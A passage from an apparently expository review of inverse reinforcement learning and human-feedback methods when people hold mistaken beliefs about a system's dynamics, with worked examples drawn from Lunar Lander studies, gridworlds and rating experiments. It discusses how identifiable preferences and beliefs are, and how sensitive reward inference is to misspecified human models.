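A standard method of inverse reinforcement learning failed when it assumed that the user knew the real dynamics, but it learned accurate rewards when it used the dynamics estimated by inverse soft Q-learning. A third method, which estimated rewards and dynamics together, did better than acting at random but much worse than this two-stage approach. It was adapted from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016), whose formulation allows an agent's beliefs to differ from the real dynamics. Reddy and colleagues note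 that the original algorithm and experiments nevertheless kept the two equal.

The comparison shows that it helps to observe people on tasks with known goals. The two-stage method learned from such tasks, while the joint method had to infer the goals and the dynamics at once. Inverse soft Q-learning can in principle also run with unknown rewards, but Reddy and colleagues found that this usually made the correct dynamics too difficult to learn.

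### Carrying out what the person meant

An assistant can use the estimated dynamics without knowing the person's goal. When the person presses a button, the assistant works out which next state they expect, then takes the action that comes closest to producing that state in reality. Reddy and colleagues call this internal-to-real dynamics transfer. If a user in the grid presses "left" expecting to move left, but "left" actually moves down, the assistant takes whichever action moves left.

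In general the person may expect a range of outcomes, so the assistant compares probability distributions. It chooses the action a that minimises

D_KL( T_A(s'|s,a_h) ‖ T_W(s'|s,a) )

where a_h is the action the person entered and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another.

This corrects how a person carries out each step but leaves a mistaken plan in place. The frightened walker sets out along the long path and correctly expects to end up a little further along it, so the assistant does nothing and the walker takes the detour. To help this walker, an assistant would have to infer the rewards and then plan a route using the real dynamics.

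### Landing a spacecraft with the wrong physics

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine possible landing sites counted as a separate training task. After 9 to 18 practice episodes, every participant played 45 episodes without assistance and 45 with it, and the order varied between participants.

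Seven settings, including engine power and game speed, control the game's physics. The researchers could run the game but had no formula for its dynamics, so they drew 100 random combinations of settings and estimated how much weight to give each. Although they designed the method to search continuous possibilities, here it chose from a list, as Rafferty and colleagues' programs do. The only differences were that this list was longer and drawn at random.

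Game speed affected the results far more than the other six settings. The researchers then varied only game speed, keeping the others at their defaults, and found that a slower game than the real one explained people's play best. Slower speed also weakens the forces in the game, which fits the researchers' impression that players often crashed because they underestimated gravity.

With assistance, players landed successfully significantly more often (F(1,11) = 109.58, p < 0.0001) and crashed significantly less often (F(1,11) = 126.33, p < 0.0001). They also rated the game on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

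| Statement | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I improved over time | 3.08 | 5.83 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |

Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the one for "My actions were carried out". The last two rows show that players felt the unassisted game was not doing what they intended, although it did exactly what they told it to do. They felt more in control with assistance, even though it could replace their commands. Even with assistance, players on average disagreed that they had avoided crashing.

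### Slow reactions or a false belief

Reddy and colleagues interpret the slower game speed as a belief about the game's physics. People who understand the physics could produce the same result by reacting slowly.

Suppose a lander is falling at 2 metres per second. Its engine can slow it by 2 metres per second every second, but gravity cancels half of that. To land gently, the player must fire the engine 2 metres above the ground. A player who knows this but reacts a quarter of a second late will fire at about 1.5 metres. Another player reacts instantly but thinks gravity is two-thirds of its real strength, so this player expects 1.5 metres to be enough and fires there too. Ignoring the little speed the first player gains while reacting, both hit the ground at 1 metre per second.

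An observer could tell the slow player from the mistaken one by watching faster descents. At 4 metres per second, the correct height is 8 metres, but the slow player fires at about 7 metres and the mistaken one at 6. But the observer's model would have to allow for reaction time. The candidate models in the Lunar Lander study differed only in their physics, so they could account for slow reactions only as wrong physics. Golub and colleagues did include a delay in their model of the monkeys.

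Reddy and colleagues themselves suggest another explanation, that a person may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler model because the real ones are too demanding. Such a player might correctly predict where the lander would be one second later if asked while the game was paused, but still fire too late during play.

The fitted model was also much the same for every participant. The researchers assisted each new participant with a model trained on the unassisted play of all previous participants, then checked that the new participant's own data gave the same result. A misconception common among beginners could explain this similarity, but so could a limit that all people share, such as reaction time.

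Reddy and colleagues argue that successful assistance gives confidence in the fitted dynamics, because nobody can directly observe a person's true internal model. But the assistance also reduced the lander's average speed by 30%, which gives players more time to react whether or not their beliefs were estimated correctly. Players switched between actions 84 times a minute with assistance and 18 times without, which shows that they could press buttons faster than they did in the unassisted game, but not how long they took to notice that they needed to. The study compared assistance only with no assistance. A better test would add a condition in which the computer slows the craft by the same amount without using the players' estimated beliefs.

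The distinction hardly matters for landing the craft, since all these players want to land safely. It matters when an observer uses the fitted model to interpret a different choice. Suppose the slow player above sets an autopilot in advance to fire the engine at 2 metres. The player chooses the correct height because they don't have to react quickly. An observer who thinks the player believes 1.5 metres is enough would wrongly conclude that they want an extra half metre of safety margin. So a model can fit someone's play well without describing what they believe.

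Reddy and colleagues also acknowledge that the dynamics they estimated were simple, with at most seven parameters in the continuous tasks by their count (the point mass actually has eight). They say larger models would need a better way to choose between dynamics that fit equally well. The simulations also had about a thousand times as much data as each player provided in the Lunar Lander study. Rawat and Rust describe newer methods in economics that use a similar penalty for Bellman error and represent values with neural networks in much larger problems. These methods need less computation, but an observer using them still can't tell whether a fitted model is what the person believes.

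### People who are still learning

Inverse soft Q-learning assumes that the person's beliefs stay fixed while the observer collects data. The Lunar Lander players had practised, and when they played without assistance they tended to disagree that they had improved over time, so the assumption may have been reasonable for them. It is a poor assumption for someone using a machine for the first time.

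Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, let the internal model change with experience. If θ_t describes what the person believes at time t, then

θ_(t+1) = f(θ_0, states seen so far, actions taken so far)

The observer estimates both the starting belief θ_0 and the learning rule f from people's actions. This generally takes a lot of computation, because the person plans with different dynamics at every step. Tian and colleagues simplify the physics to a linear form and the rewards to a quadratic one, which gives a formula for the best action under any belief. They represent f with a neural network, so they don't have to assume that people learn in a particular way.

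Once a robot has such a model, it can choose movements that teach the person how it works. In simulations, this corrected people's beliefs much faster than leaving them to learn alone. The robot usually stopped intervening once the person's beliefs were accurate enough, but it had to keep helping one simulated learner who ignored small surprises while steering a robot arm. Real people might also keep small misconceptions if the resulting errors are too small to notice.

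Tian and colleagues then tested the method with a real robot arm that people steered with hand gestures. Software made the arm drift in one direction, which the participants had to discover. The researchers used data from 12 people to estimate how people learn, and tested the teaching on 10 others. The robot exaggerated the drift at first, and participants' commands were closer to optimal with teaching than without (p = 0.001). The participants did not notice any improvement in their performance or understanding, although they spent only a few minutes with each version.

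This study can't show directly what participants believed either, so Tian and colleagues measured how far the participants' commands were from the best ones. They warn that if a person has some other bias, such as thinking only a few steps ahead, the neural network will adjust its parameters to compensate. The robot could then try to correct a belief the person does not have.

### Experts who are right

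Other researchers use similar mathematics for people who understand their task well. *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning* (2024) uses the near-optimal actions of experts to estimate the real dynamics. An expert's choice is evidence about what would have happened if they had acted differently, which recordings of actual outcomes may not show. The method works only if the expert is right about the dynamics. An observer who applied it to the frightened walker would conclude that the edge was slippery.

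Economists also infer beliefs from choices when they know what people want. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated professional tennis players' beliefs about how serve direction affects the chance of winning. The researchers could reasonably assume that every server wants to win the game, and they restricted the form the beliefs could take.

*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) drops the requirement of a known goal. Its algorithms estimate an expert's rewards and internal model of the dynamics together, starting from a prior about how accurate that model is. In simulated robot tasks, they outperformed existing methods that learn from recorded behaviour. The resulting policy was more robust when the prior treated the expert as highly accurate. That prior suits an expert, but with a beginner it would make the algorithms more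 likely to interpret mistakes as preferences.

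## Can preferences and mistaken dynamics be told apart?

An observer who knows neither what a person wants nor how they think the world works has to infer both from the same actions. The two-path example shows the difficulty. The edge is in fact safe, so a well-informed walker with ordinary tastes values the short path at 8 points and the long one at 4. The observer considers three hypotheses. The walker may have ordinary tastes and accurate beliefs (prior probability 0.8), may believe that the chance of a slip is 0.5 (0.1), or may like the long path by an extra 8 points (0.1). On the map with the edge, the walker takes the long path. Later, on a map with the same path lengths but no edge, the walker takes the short path.

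| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of taking the long path by the edge | Posterior after the detour | Posterior after the short path on the second map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 0.8 | 0.018 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Believes a slip has probability 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Likes the long path by 8 points | 0.1 | 0.982 | 0.46 | 0.02 |

One detour nearly rules out the well-informed walker with ordinary tastes, but leaves fear and liking almost equally likely. More detours along the same edge hardly help. After ten, the odds are still only about 54 to 46 in favour of fear. If the liking were worth 10 points, the two hypotheses would predict exactly the same behaviour there, and no number of walks could separate them.

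The second map works because the belief about slipping has no effect where there is no edge. If p is the believed chance of a slip and w is how much the walker likes the long path, then the long path is worth w + 20p − 4 points more to the walker than the short one at the edge, and w − 4 points more on the second map. The observer can learn w from walks on the second map, and then work out p from walks by the edge, which reveal only the sum w + 20p.

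This assumes that the preference is for long paths everywhere. Suppose another walker knows the edge is safe but has vertigo, and dislikes walking beside it by 10 points. This walker makes the same choices as the frightened one on both maps. To tell them apart, the observer could put a net under the edge, so that a walker who slipped would lose 1 point instead of 20. The frightened walker would then value the short path at 7.5 and take it, while the walker with vertigo would still value it at −2. The observer needs to change the consequences the person expects without changing anything else the person might like or dislike. The difference matters to an assistant because the frightened walker would benefit from being led along the edge and the walker with vertigo would not.

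### When the beliefs are known

Some ambiguity remains even if the observer knows exactly what the walker believes. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a standard theorem for the case where the dynamics and the discount γ are fixed. Noisily rational behaviour stays the same if the reward changes from R to

R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + Φ(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) Φ(s')

where Φ can be any bounded function of the state. The extra terms move reward from one step to another without changing which actions are better, so even unlimited data cannot determine R completely. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that combining several environments reduces this ambiguity.

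If the person is right about the dynamics, all these rewards recommend the same actions in that environment. If the person is wrong, the T in the formula is the dynamics they believe in, and the rewards may recommend different actions under the real dynamics. For example, two walkers might both believe that the chance of slipping on the short path along the edge is 0.5. The first would lose 20 points by slipping. The second would lose 10, but also dislikes the short path by 5. Both value the short path at −2 and the long path at 4, so they behave identically. In reality nobody slips, so the short path is worth 8 to the first walker and 3 to the second. The first would therefore do better on the short path, and the second on the long path.

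### Any reward can fit any behaviour

So far the observer has assumed that the walker is noisily rational, given their beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They define a planner as any rule that turns a reward function into a policy, so a person's planner includes all their biases and false beliefs. An explanation of a policy π is a planner P and a reward function R with P(R) = π.

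Their first theorem is that any reward can explain any policy. To prove it, they choose a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward is. The walker's detours are therefore compatible with wanting to reach the goal, wanting to avoid it, or not caring about it. An assistant that knows only the policy also has no safe choice. Whatever it does, under some compatible reward it falls short of the best outcome by at least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

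More observation doesn't help, because the theorem already grants the observer perfect knowledge of the environment and of what the person would do in every state. The usual remedy for too many explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and find that some absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be:

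- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces π regardless.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for each action that π prescribes and 0 for any other, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person loses 1 for each action that π prescribes, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce π, so it cannot be much shorter than a description of π. Each absurd explanation needs only that description and a few lines of code. We also can't use simplicity to tell whether a person is pursuing a goal or avoiding it. If a planner P and a reward R explain someone's behaviour, so do the reversed reward −R and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it is given. The reversed pair takes almost no more code.

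These results hold for any programming language in which such operations are short. To design a language that makes the right explanation shortest, someone would first have to know the right explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of someone's wants and biases is more complex than the absurd ones, since it has to include details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They support this with qualitative arguments, such as people's disagreements about what counts as rational. The problem of the reversed reward does not depend on the conjecture.

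Assuming that a person's only irrationality is false beliefs about dynamics rules out planners that ignore the reward, but preferences and mistaken dynamics still can't be told apart if those beliefs can be anything. For example, suppose a walker would gain 20 points by slipping, knows the edge is safe, and believes that half the people who take the long path slip there. This walker values the long path at 14 and the short one at 8, and so takes the long path exactly as often as the frightened walker. The detours alone don't rule out this explanation. An observer can dismiss it only because people rarely have such wants and beliefs.

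### Replies to the impossibility argument

People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and cannot be learned from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and suggest giving a small set of them to any system that infers preferences.

They also consider looking inside the agent. Suppose Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls a confident bet from Bob. She may want to win money and be judging her chances from her cards, or she may want Bob to win and be judging his chances from his manner. If Alice were a computer program, its code could show which estimate it used, provided its variable names meant what they appeared to mean. With a human Alice, an observer would watch other hands, including some where she knew what Bob held. This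 comparison works like the second map and also assumes that her wants stay the same.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This does not rule out reversed rewards, since someone could pursue the opposite of what they want in every environment. The paper therefore adds one of two assumptions: either the person is close to optimal, or the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. Reddy and colleagues also make the latter assumption when they train on several tasks with known goals.

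Assuming that people act close to optimally is reasonable when someone has a mild misconception. It is less safe when a false belief leads someone to do the worst possible thing, because the observer would then have reason to think the person wanted the result.

### What economists can identify from choices

Economists narrow the range of planners by assuming that people choose optimally given their beliefs, apart from random influences that the observer cannot see. Rawat and Rust describe structural econometrics as an attempt to infer rewards, beliefs and the discount factor from choices. Many studies avoid having to infer beliefs by assuming that they are correct. *Dynamic Discrete-Continuous Choice Models* (2025) calls it standard to equate the changes people expect with the changes in the data. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) allows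 people to overvalue the present, but it also takes their expectations from the observed changes.

An, Hu and Xiao (2021), in *Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations*, allow people to have wrong beliefs about how the state changes. They show that choices can identify both preferences and beliefs, whether people plan for a limited time or indefinitely. In an earlier version of the paper, An and colleagues derive a formula for calculating these beliefs directly from observed choice probabilities.

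A simplified example shows how this is possible. Each year a woman either works or stays at home, and the observer sets the value of staying at home to 0. Data on many similar women show how often they work:

| Year | Current wage | Share who work | Value of working, compared with staying at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year before retirement | low | 50% | 0 |
| Last year before retirement | high | 88% | 2 |
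| One year earlier | low | 73% | 1 |

In the last year the women have no future wages to consider, so their choices show how much they value working at each wage. Under the soft value formula, the last year as a whole is worth log(1 + 1) = 0.69 on a low wage and log(1 + e²) = 2.13 on a high one, a difference of 1.43. A year earlier, women on a low wage value working 1 point more than they will in their last year. If their tastes have not changed, the extra point must come from the hope of a higher wage. With no discounting, they must believe that a year's work raises their chance of a high wage by 1/1.43, or 0.70. If employment records show that it raises the chance by only 0.40, they are too optimistic.

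Like the map without an edge, the last year removes the consequences that the women may be wrong about. The calculation fails if the women enjoy work less in their last year, since it would count that change in taste as a belief about wages. It also relies on setting the value of staying at home to 0 at either wage, which removes the ambiguity that Φ would otherwise create.

An and colleagues' result does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's, because Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner. An and colleagues tested their estimator on simulated data, then used it to study women's labour decisions in a long-running American household survey. Only separate evidence, such as the women's own reports of the wages they expected, could show whether they actually held the estimated beliefs.

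Theoretical work on inverse reinforcement learning handles beliefs differently. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) includes the dynamics in the behavioural model, the rule that turns a reward into a policy, and examines which rewards produce the same policy under a given model. For a person with a false belief about the dynamics, the model has to contain T_A. An observer who uses T_W instead has the wrong model, and the question is then how much this error distorts the inferred reward.

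### Estimating both at once

The joint method that Reddy and colleagues compared with their own starts from a general statement of the problem. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, the unknowns are the reward, the agent's internal dynamics and the real dynamics. The method chooses all three to maximise

Σ [log π(a|s; R, T_A) + log T_W(s'|s,a)]

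over every recorded step. The first term measures how well the reward and the agent's beliefs explain the actions. The second measures how well the real dynamics explain what happened next. If T_A and T_W are free to differ, the recorded outcomes provide no information about the agent's beliefs, and the observer is back to separating R from T_A using actions alone.

The experiments avoid this by setting T_A equal to T_W. A simulated agent crosses a landscape taken from a satellite image, where a move succeeds with probability 0.8 on open ground and 0.3 in forest. The agent's choices then provide information about the real dynamics. If it goes a long way round a forest, the forest is probably hard to cross, even if no recording shows an attempt. The joint method estimated the dynamics more accurately than methods that used only the recorded outcomes, and needed far fewer demonstrations to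 predict the agent's behaviour well. It also did better when the researchers transferred the estimates to a second landscape.

Like any method that assumes the agent is right about the dynamics, this one would adopt an agent's false belief about forests. Herman, Gindele and colleagues leave the difference between the agent's beliefs and the real dynamics to future work.

### Learning a person's biases from examples

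An observer might not want to specify the person's mistakes in advance. Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's whole planner, which takes a map and a reward as input and produces a policy. They then inferred the reward by adjusting it until the network's policy matched the demonstrator's.

They tried two versions. The first learned the planner from 7,000 maps with known rewards, then inferred the rewards on 1,000 others. The second, which had no known rewards, learned to imitate an optimal planner on simulated data, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 demonstrations. Each map was a 14-by-14 grid with a reward or penalty on seven squares, and each move could fail and send the demonstrator sideways.

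All the demonstrators were simulated. Some were short-sighted or gave in to temptation, but only two kinds misjudged the dynamics. Overconfident demonstrators thought the most likely result of a move was even more likely than it was, and so took risky short cuts. Underconfident ones made the opposite mistake and took long detours around penalties, like the frightened walker. Each kind had a version that always took the action it thought best and a version that chose noisily. The scores show how much of the maximum reward an agent earned by planning with the inferred rewards:

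| Demonstrator | Assumed optimal | Assumed noisily rational | Planner learned from known rewards | Planner and rewards learned together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 86.7% |
| Underconfident | 88.0% | 74.7% | 86.7% | 88.5% |
| Overconfident, noisy | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% |
| Underconfident, noisy | 86.7% | 91.3% | 91.2% | 92.4% |

Averaged over all twelve demonstrators in the study, both learned planners beat both fixed assumptions, but they had little or no advantage for demonstrators who misjudged the dynamics. Learning a planner avoided the errors caused by a bad assumption about noise, but a fixed assumption that was right about the noise did about as well. For overconfident demonstrators, that fixed assumption beat the planner learned from known rewards. Learning helped most with noisy demonstrators who were open to temptation.

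Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality often works because, if demonstrators eventually reach the best square, the observer can find it without understanding how they got there. If so, false beliefs about slipping changed the route more than the destination. Since the score depended mostly on the destination, the test did not often require the observer to separate a preference from a mistaken belief.

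The neural network also planned imperfectly. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner scored 98.1%, while the planner learned from known rewards scored 86.9%. Without noise, the exact planner scored 97.5% with the overconfident demonstrator and 98.9% with the underconfident one, even though it ignored their false beliefs. It scored only 8.7% with the noisy overconfident demonstrator, so exact planning does not make up for a bad assumption about noise.

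Another result illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. When Shah and colleagues trained the planner and the rewards together without first teaching the network to plan well, the inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum. Yet this version predicted behaviour best. After the researchers moved the walls, it predicted 72.8% of the overconfident demonstrator's actions, against 63.7% for the version that had first learned to plan. Choosing the explanation that best predicted behaviour would therefore have meant choosing one that was almost useless for working out what the demonstrator wanted.

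### How much a slightly wrong model matters

No observer will have a perfect model of another person. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask how much a small error in the model can distort the inferred reward. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real policy and the assumed one, and the reward error by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

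In the worst case, a tiny error in the model of a person's behavior can make the inferred reward badly wrong. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, Hong and colleagues construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every state. The recorded actions are also the ones this person is most likely to take, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

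In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ sets whether they prefer low numbers (θ near 0) or high ones (θ near 1). The person behaves as the observer's model predicts, except that when θ is near 0 they greatly overvalue a tiny range of numbers around 1. If the observer sees them pick 1, the observer infers that θ is near 1 when it is really near 0. This error arises only if the person is biased about exactly the actions the observer recorded, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

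They can bound the error if both the real and the assumed policies are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, this means that if raising a parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make the action attractive again. The expected errors then satisfy

E[(reward error)²] ≤ (2/c) × E[model error]

where c measures how strongly the condition holds. The condition can fail in ordinary problems. Hong and colleagues give a grid of nine squares where moving up is best when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

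The bound on the squared distance between the rewards is proportional to the model error, so halving the model error reduces the guaranteed distance by only about 30%. The bound is also weak when people's choices are nearly certain. In the two-path example, if the liking w is the unknown parameter and the walker values one path 6 points above the other, c can be at most about 0.0025, which makes 2/c more than 800.

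For a false belief about dynamics, Hong and colleagues also show that the model error is at most

2|A| R_max Δ / (1 − γ)²

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max the largest reward, and Δ the largest gap between the believed and assumed probabilities for any action, summed over outcomes. In their gridworlds, with five actions, a top reward of 3 and γ = 0.98, this comes to 75,000Δ. If a person thinks moves go astray 20% of the time when the real figure is 30%, Δ is 0.2 and the limit is 15,000, far too high to be informative. The experiments are therefore better evidence about errors of a realistic size.

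In those gridworlds, a demonstrator could head past squares of lava to a distant goal worth 3 points, or stop at a nearer square worth 1. Moves went astray 30% of the time, but the demonstrator believed this happened less often, so it took the dangerous trip too readily. This is a harder test than Shah and colleagues' grids, because the false belief can change the destination as well as the route. The observer assumed the demonstrator's beliefs were accurate and inferred the value of the goal. On all three maps, when the false belief changed behaviour only slightly, the error in the inferred value was also small. The same false belief distorted the inferred value more on one map than on the others, but it also changed the demonstrator's behaviour more there.

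In the two-path example, the error is proportional to the false belief. After enough walks, an observer who ignores the fear will infer a liking worth 20p points, where p is the believed probability of slipping. The error is 2 points if p is 0.1 and 10 points if p is 0.5. Ignoring the fear is therefore tolerable only when the walker misjudges the odds slightly.

Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing a version of Lunar Lander in which the observer had to infer the position of the landing pad. The players tended to crash before moving far enough sideways, which the researchers attribute to a failure to allow for gravity. The researchers trained a single policy to imitate all ten players, then gave the observer a series of models of the players, ranging from near-optimal play to this policy. The observer inferred the pad's position more accurately as the model came closer to the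 players' real behaviour.

This supports the view that better models of people lead to better inferences about what they want. But the researchers could move the model towards the players' behaviour only because they already had a policy that imitated it. The analysis also assumes that a correct model would leave only one possible reward, and each experiment had a single unknown number to infer. An observer of the frightened walker has to infer at least two numbers, p and w. A model that gets both wrong can still predict every choice the walker makes by the edge.

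## Human feedback given under mistaken dynamics

Developers often train AI systems by asking people to judge behaviour instead of observing how people act. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person rates what a system did or picks the better of two attempts, and a program fits a reward function that explains those judgements. The system then learns to maximise that reward. The person doesn't need to be able to do the task, but they need some idea of what the system's actions lead to in order to judge them, and people may know less about the effects of a robot's actions than about the effects of their own.

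Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on hardwood. It sensibly cleans every room except the living room, which has a hardwood floor. An owner who doesn't know about the problem gives it a low rating. A program that assumes the owner knows would have to explain the rating by something else the owner disliked in the robot's behaviour.

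### Ratings depend on what the rater expects

Gong and Zhang assume that a rater works out what the robot should do, given the rater's own wants R and beliefs T_A about how the robot works, and then marks the robot on how closely it matches. For a demonstration with actions a_1 to a_n in states s_1 to s_n,

rating = M × [π(a_1|s_1) × … × π(a_n|s_n)]^(1/n)

M is the highest possible rating, and π is the noisily rational policy that follows from R and T_A. The nth root stops demonstrations from scoring lower just because they contain more actions.

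Suppose a robot takes the short path along the safe edge, and two people with the walker's tastes rate this choice out of 10. A well-informed rater would take the short path 98% of the time, so they rate it 9.8. A rater who believes that the chance of a slip is 0.5 would almost never take it, so they rate it 0.02. A program that ignored this rater's mistaken belief would wrongly infer from the low rating that they dislike the short path.

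Gong and Zhang's program infers the wants and the beliefs together. The wants are a list of weights w on features of the state, and the beliefs are a table of probabilities for every state and action. Calculating the exact posterior would be too hard, so they use variational inference, which picks a simple family of distributions q and adjusts q to be as close to the posterior as possible. The program maximises

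E_q[log P(ratings | w, T_A) + log P(w) + log P(T_A) − log q(w) − log q(T_A)]

In each round, the method draws samples of w and T_A from q, plans as a person with those wants and beliefs would, and predicts the ratings. It then shifts q towards the samples whose predictions closely matched the real ratings, while the other terms keep q from moving too far from the prior.

q treats wants and beliefs as independent to keep the inference manageable. If a rater gives the edge path a low mark, the right conclusion is that the rater either fears the edge or dislikes the path, but a q of this form can't express that. It will tend to favor one explanation with more certainty than the evidence supports. Gong and Zhang acknowledge that inferring beliefs as well as rewards makes the usual ambiguity of rewards worse, and they rely on priors to resolve it.

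### Reversed controls and a coffee robot

Gong and Zhang first tested the program on simulated raters in a grid of 49 squares, with a reward in one corner and a penalty in another. Some raters had "up" and "down" the wrong way round. Others had all four controls mixed up, so that they expected "up" to move the robot left, for example. The table shows how far the inferred rewards were from the true ones.

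| Method | Up and down reversed | All four controls mixed up |
|---|---|---|
| Infers wants and beliefs from ratings (Gong and Zhang) | 12.2 | 12.6 |
| Herman and colleagues' joint method, adapted to ratings | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| Gong and Zhang's method, but assuming accurate beliefs | 26.7 | 24.0 |
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning, assuming accurate beliefs | 23.3 | 28.0 |

When the rater had up and down reversed, the two methods that assumed accurate beliefs got the rewards backwards. A rater who wants the robot at the top of the grid, and thinks "down" takes it there, gives "up" low marks. A method that assumes the rater understands the buttons then infers that the rater wants the robot at the bottom.

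The simulation may make this mistake more likely than it is with real people. The rating formula compares each action with what the rater expected and doesn't account for where the action led. Someone who watched the robot press "up" and arrive at the top would probably be pleased, and might work out what the button did.

The user study therefore tests the idea better. A robot fetches coffee for someone in an office. When it rains, the robot can carry an umbrella, but it may then spill the coffee. Gong and Zhang showed one group a humanoid robot and another group a mobile robot without a human shape, each in the same seven demonstrations. They recruited 20 people for each group and kept 12 valid responses. Before rating anything, participants answered two questions on a scale from 1 to 5:

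| Question | Mobile robot | Humanoid | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is it to spill coffee while using an umbrella? | 2.92 | 3.58 | 0.047 |
| How much do you care about it getting wet? | 2.83 | 3.67 | 0.027 |

In the simulated world, the humanoid was less likely to spill than the mobile robot, but participants believed the opposite. From their ratings, Gong and Zhang's program correctly inferred that they cared more about the humanoid getting wet. The version that assumed accurate beliefs inferred that they cared more about the mobile robot. This can happen, for example, when people who expect a spill are less pleased to see the humanoid take an umbrella, and a program that assumes they know the real risk infers that they don't mind it getting wet.

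This study is a real case where the inferred preference was the opposite of the actual one, but the result rests on 24 people and two p-values not far below 0.05. The participants could not have known which robot spilled more, because the researchers decided that. The robot's appearance changed both what people wanted and what they believed, so the study can't isolate the effect of the belief.

### Choosing between fragments

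Developers more often ask people to compare two short clips than to give scores. The clips usually end before the task does, so the person has to guess what would happen next. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of a robot that is looking for treasure and loses 1 point with each step. In one clip it takes a single step to the left-hand wall, and in the other it takes two steps towards the treasure on the right. Most people would prefer the second, although the robot loses more points in it. Somebody who thinks the robot can leave through the left wall and reappear on the right would prefer the first.

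Marklund and Van Roy compare three accounts of how a person scores a clip:

| What the person scores | Formula | Beliefs that affect the score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the rewards in the clip (partial return) | Σ r(s,a) | none |
| How good each decision was (cumulative advantage) | Σ [Q(s,a) − V(s)] | what each action leads to |
| The rewards in the clip plus the prospects at its end (bootstrapped return) | Σ r(s,a) + V(s_T) | what follows the last state s_T |

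They argue for the bootstrapped return, in which V is whatever the person expects, rightly or wrongly, to gain from the last state onwards. The person then chooses noisily between the two scores.

The main theorem assumes that a reward function captures what the person wants in the long run, and that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the whole future they imagine following from it. It also assumes that these imagined futures all follow one fixed policy and one fixed set of dynamics, which may be wrong, and that the starting point does not affect how often each state occurs in the long run. Under these assumptions, some r and V reproduce all the person's choices between clips, and in any such pair, r ranks long-run futures as the person would. The false beliefs end up in V, which the learner can discard.

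It is easiest to see why this is possible when both clips end in the same state. V, the prospects from that state, is then the same for both, so the choice depends only on the rewards inside the clips. In simulations on a 5-by-5 grid, two people wanted a robot to reach the top right corner, but one of them thought it could pass through walls and come out on the other side. The learner recovered the same reward from both people. About 15,000 comparisons brought the error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, even after Marklund and Van Roy removed all pairs with the same ending. Learning was slower when V mattered more, and faster when the clips in each pair ended in the same place.

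The bootstrapped return takes the events in a clip as given. Suppose the frightened walker compares two clips that both reach the goal without a slip, one along the edge with a reward of 8 and one along the long path with a reward of 4. The walker should choose the edge clip 98% of the time, despite the fear. But if the walker judges decisions, the edge path scores −6 and the long path 0, because the walker still thinks that taking the edge was a mistake. The walker then chooses the long path 99.8% of the time. Marklund and Van Roy show that when people judge decisions using false dynamics, a learner can't recover a reward that is right for the real world by using any of the three accounts. So their method of separating goals from beliefs works only if people don't penalize a risky choice that turned out well.

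### What labellers think the agent can do

People do seem to look beyond what a clip shows. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that a labeller (someone paid to give this kind of feedback) judges each decision by how well the agent will probably carry on afterwards, rather than how well a perfect agent would. A labeller may understand perfectly how a car responds to steering and still doubt that the software will steer well. This doubt differs from a false belief about dynamics, but either can make a fast road along a cliff look dangerous.

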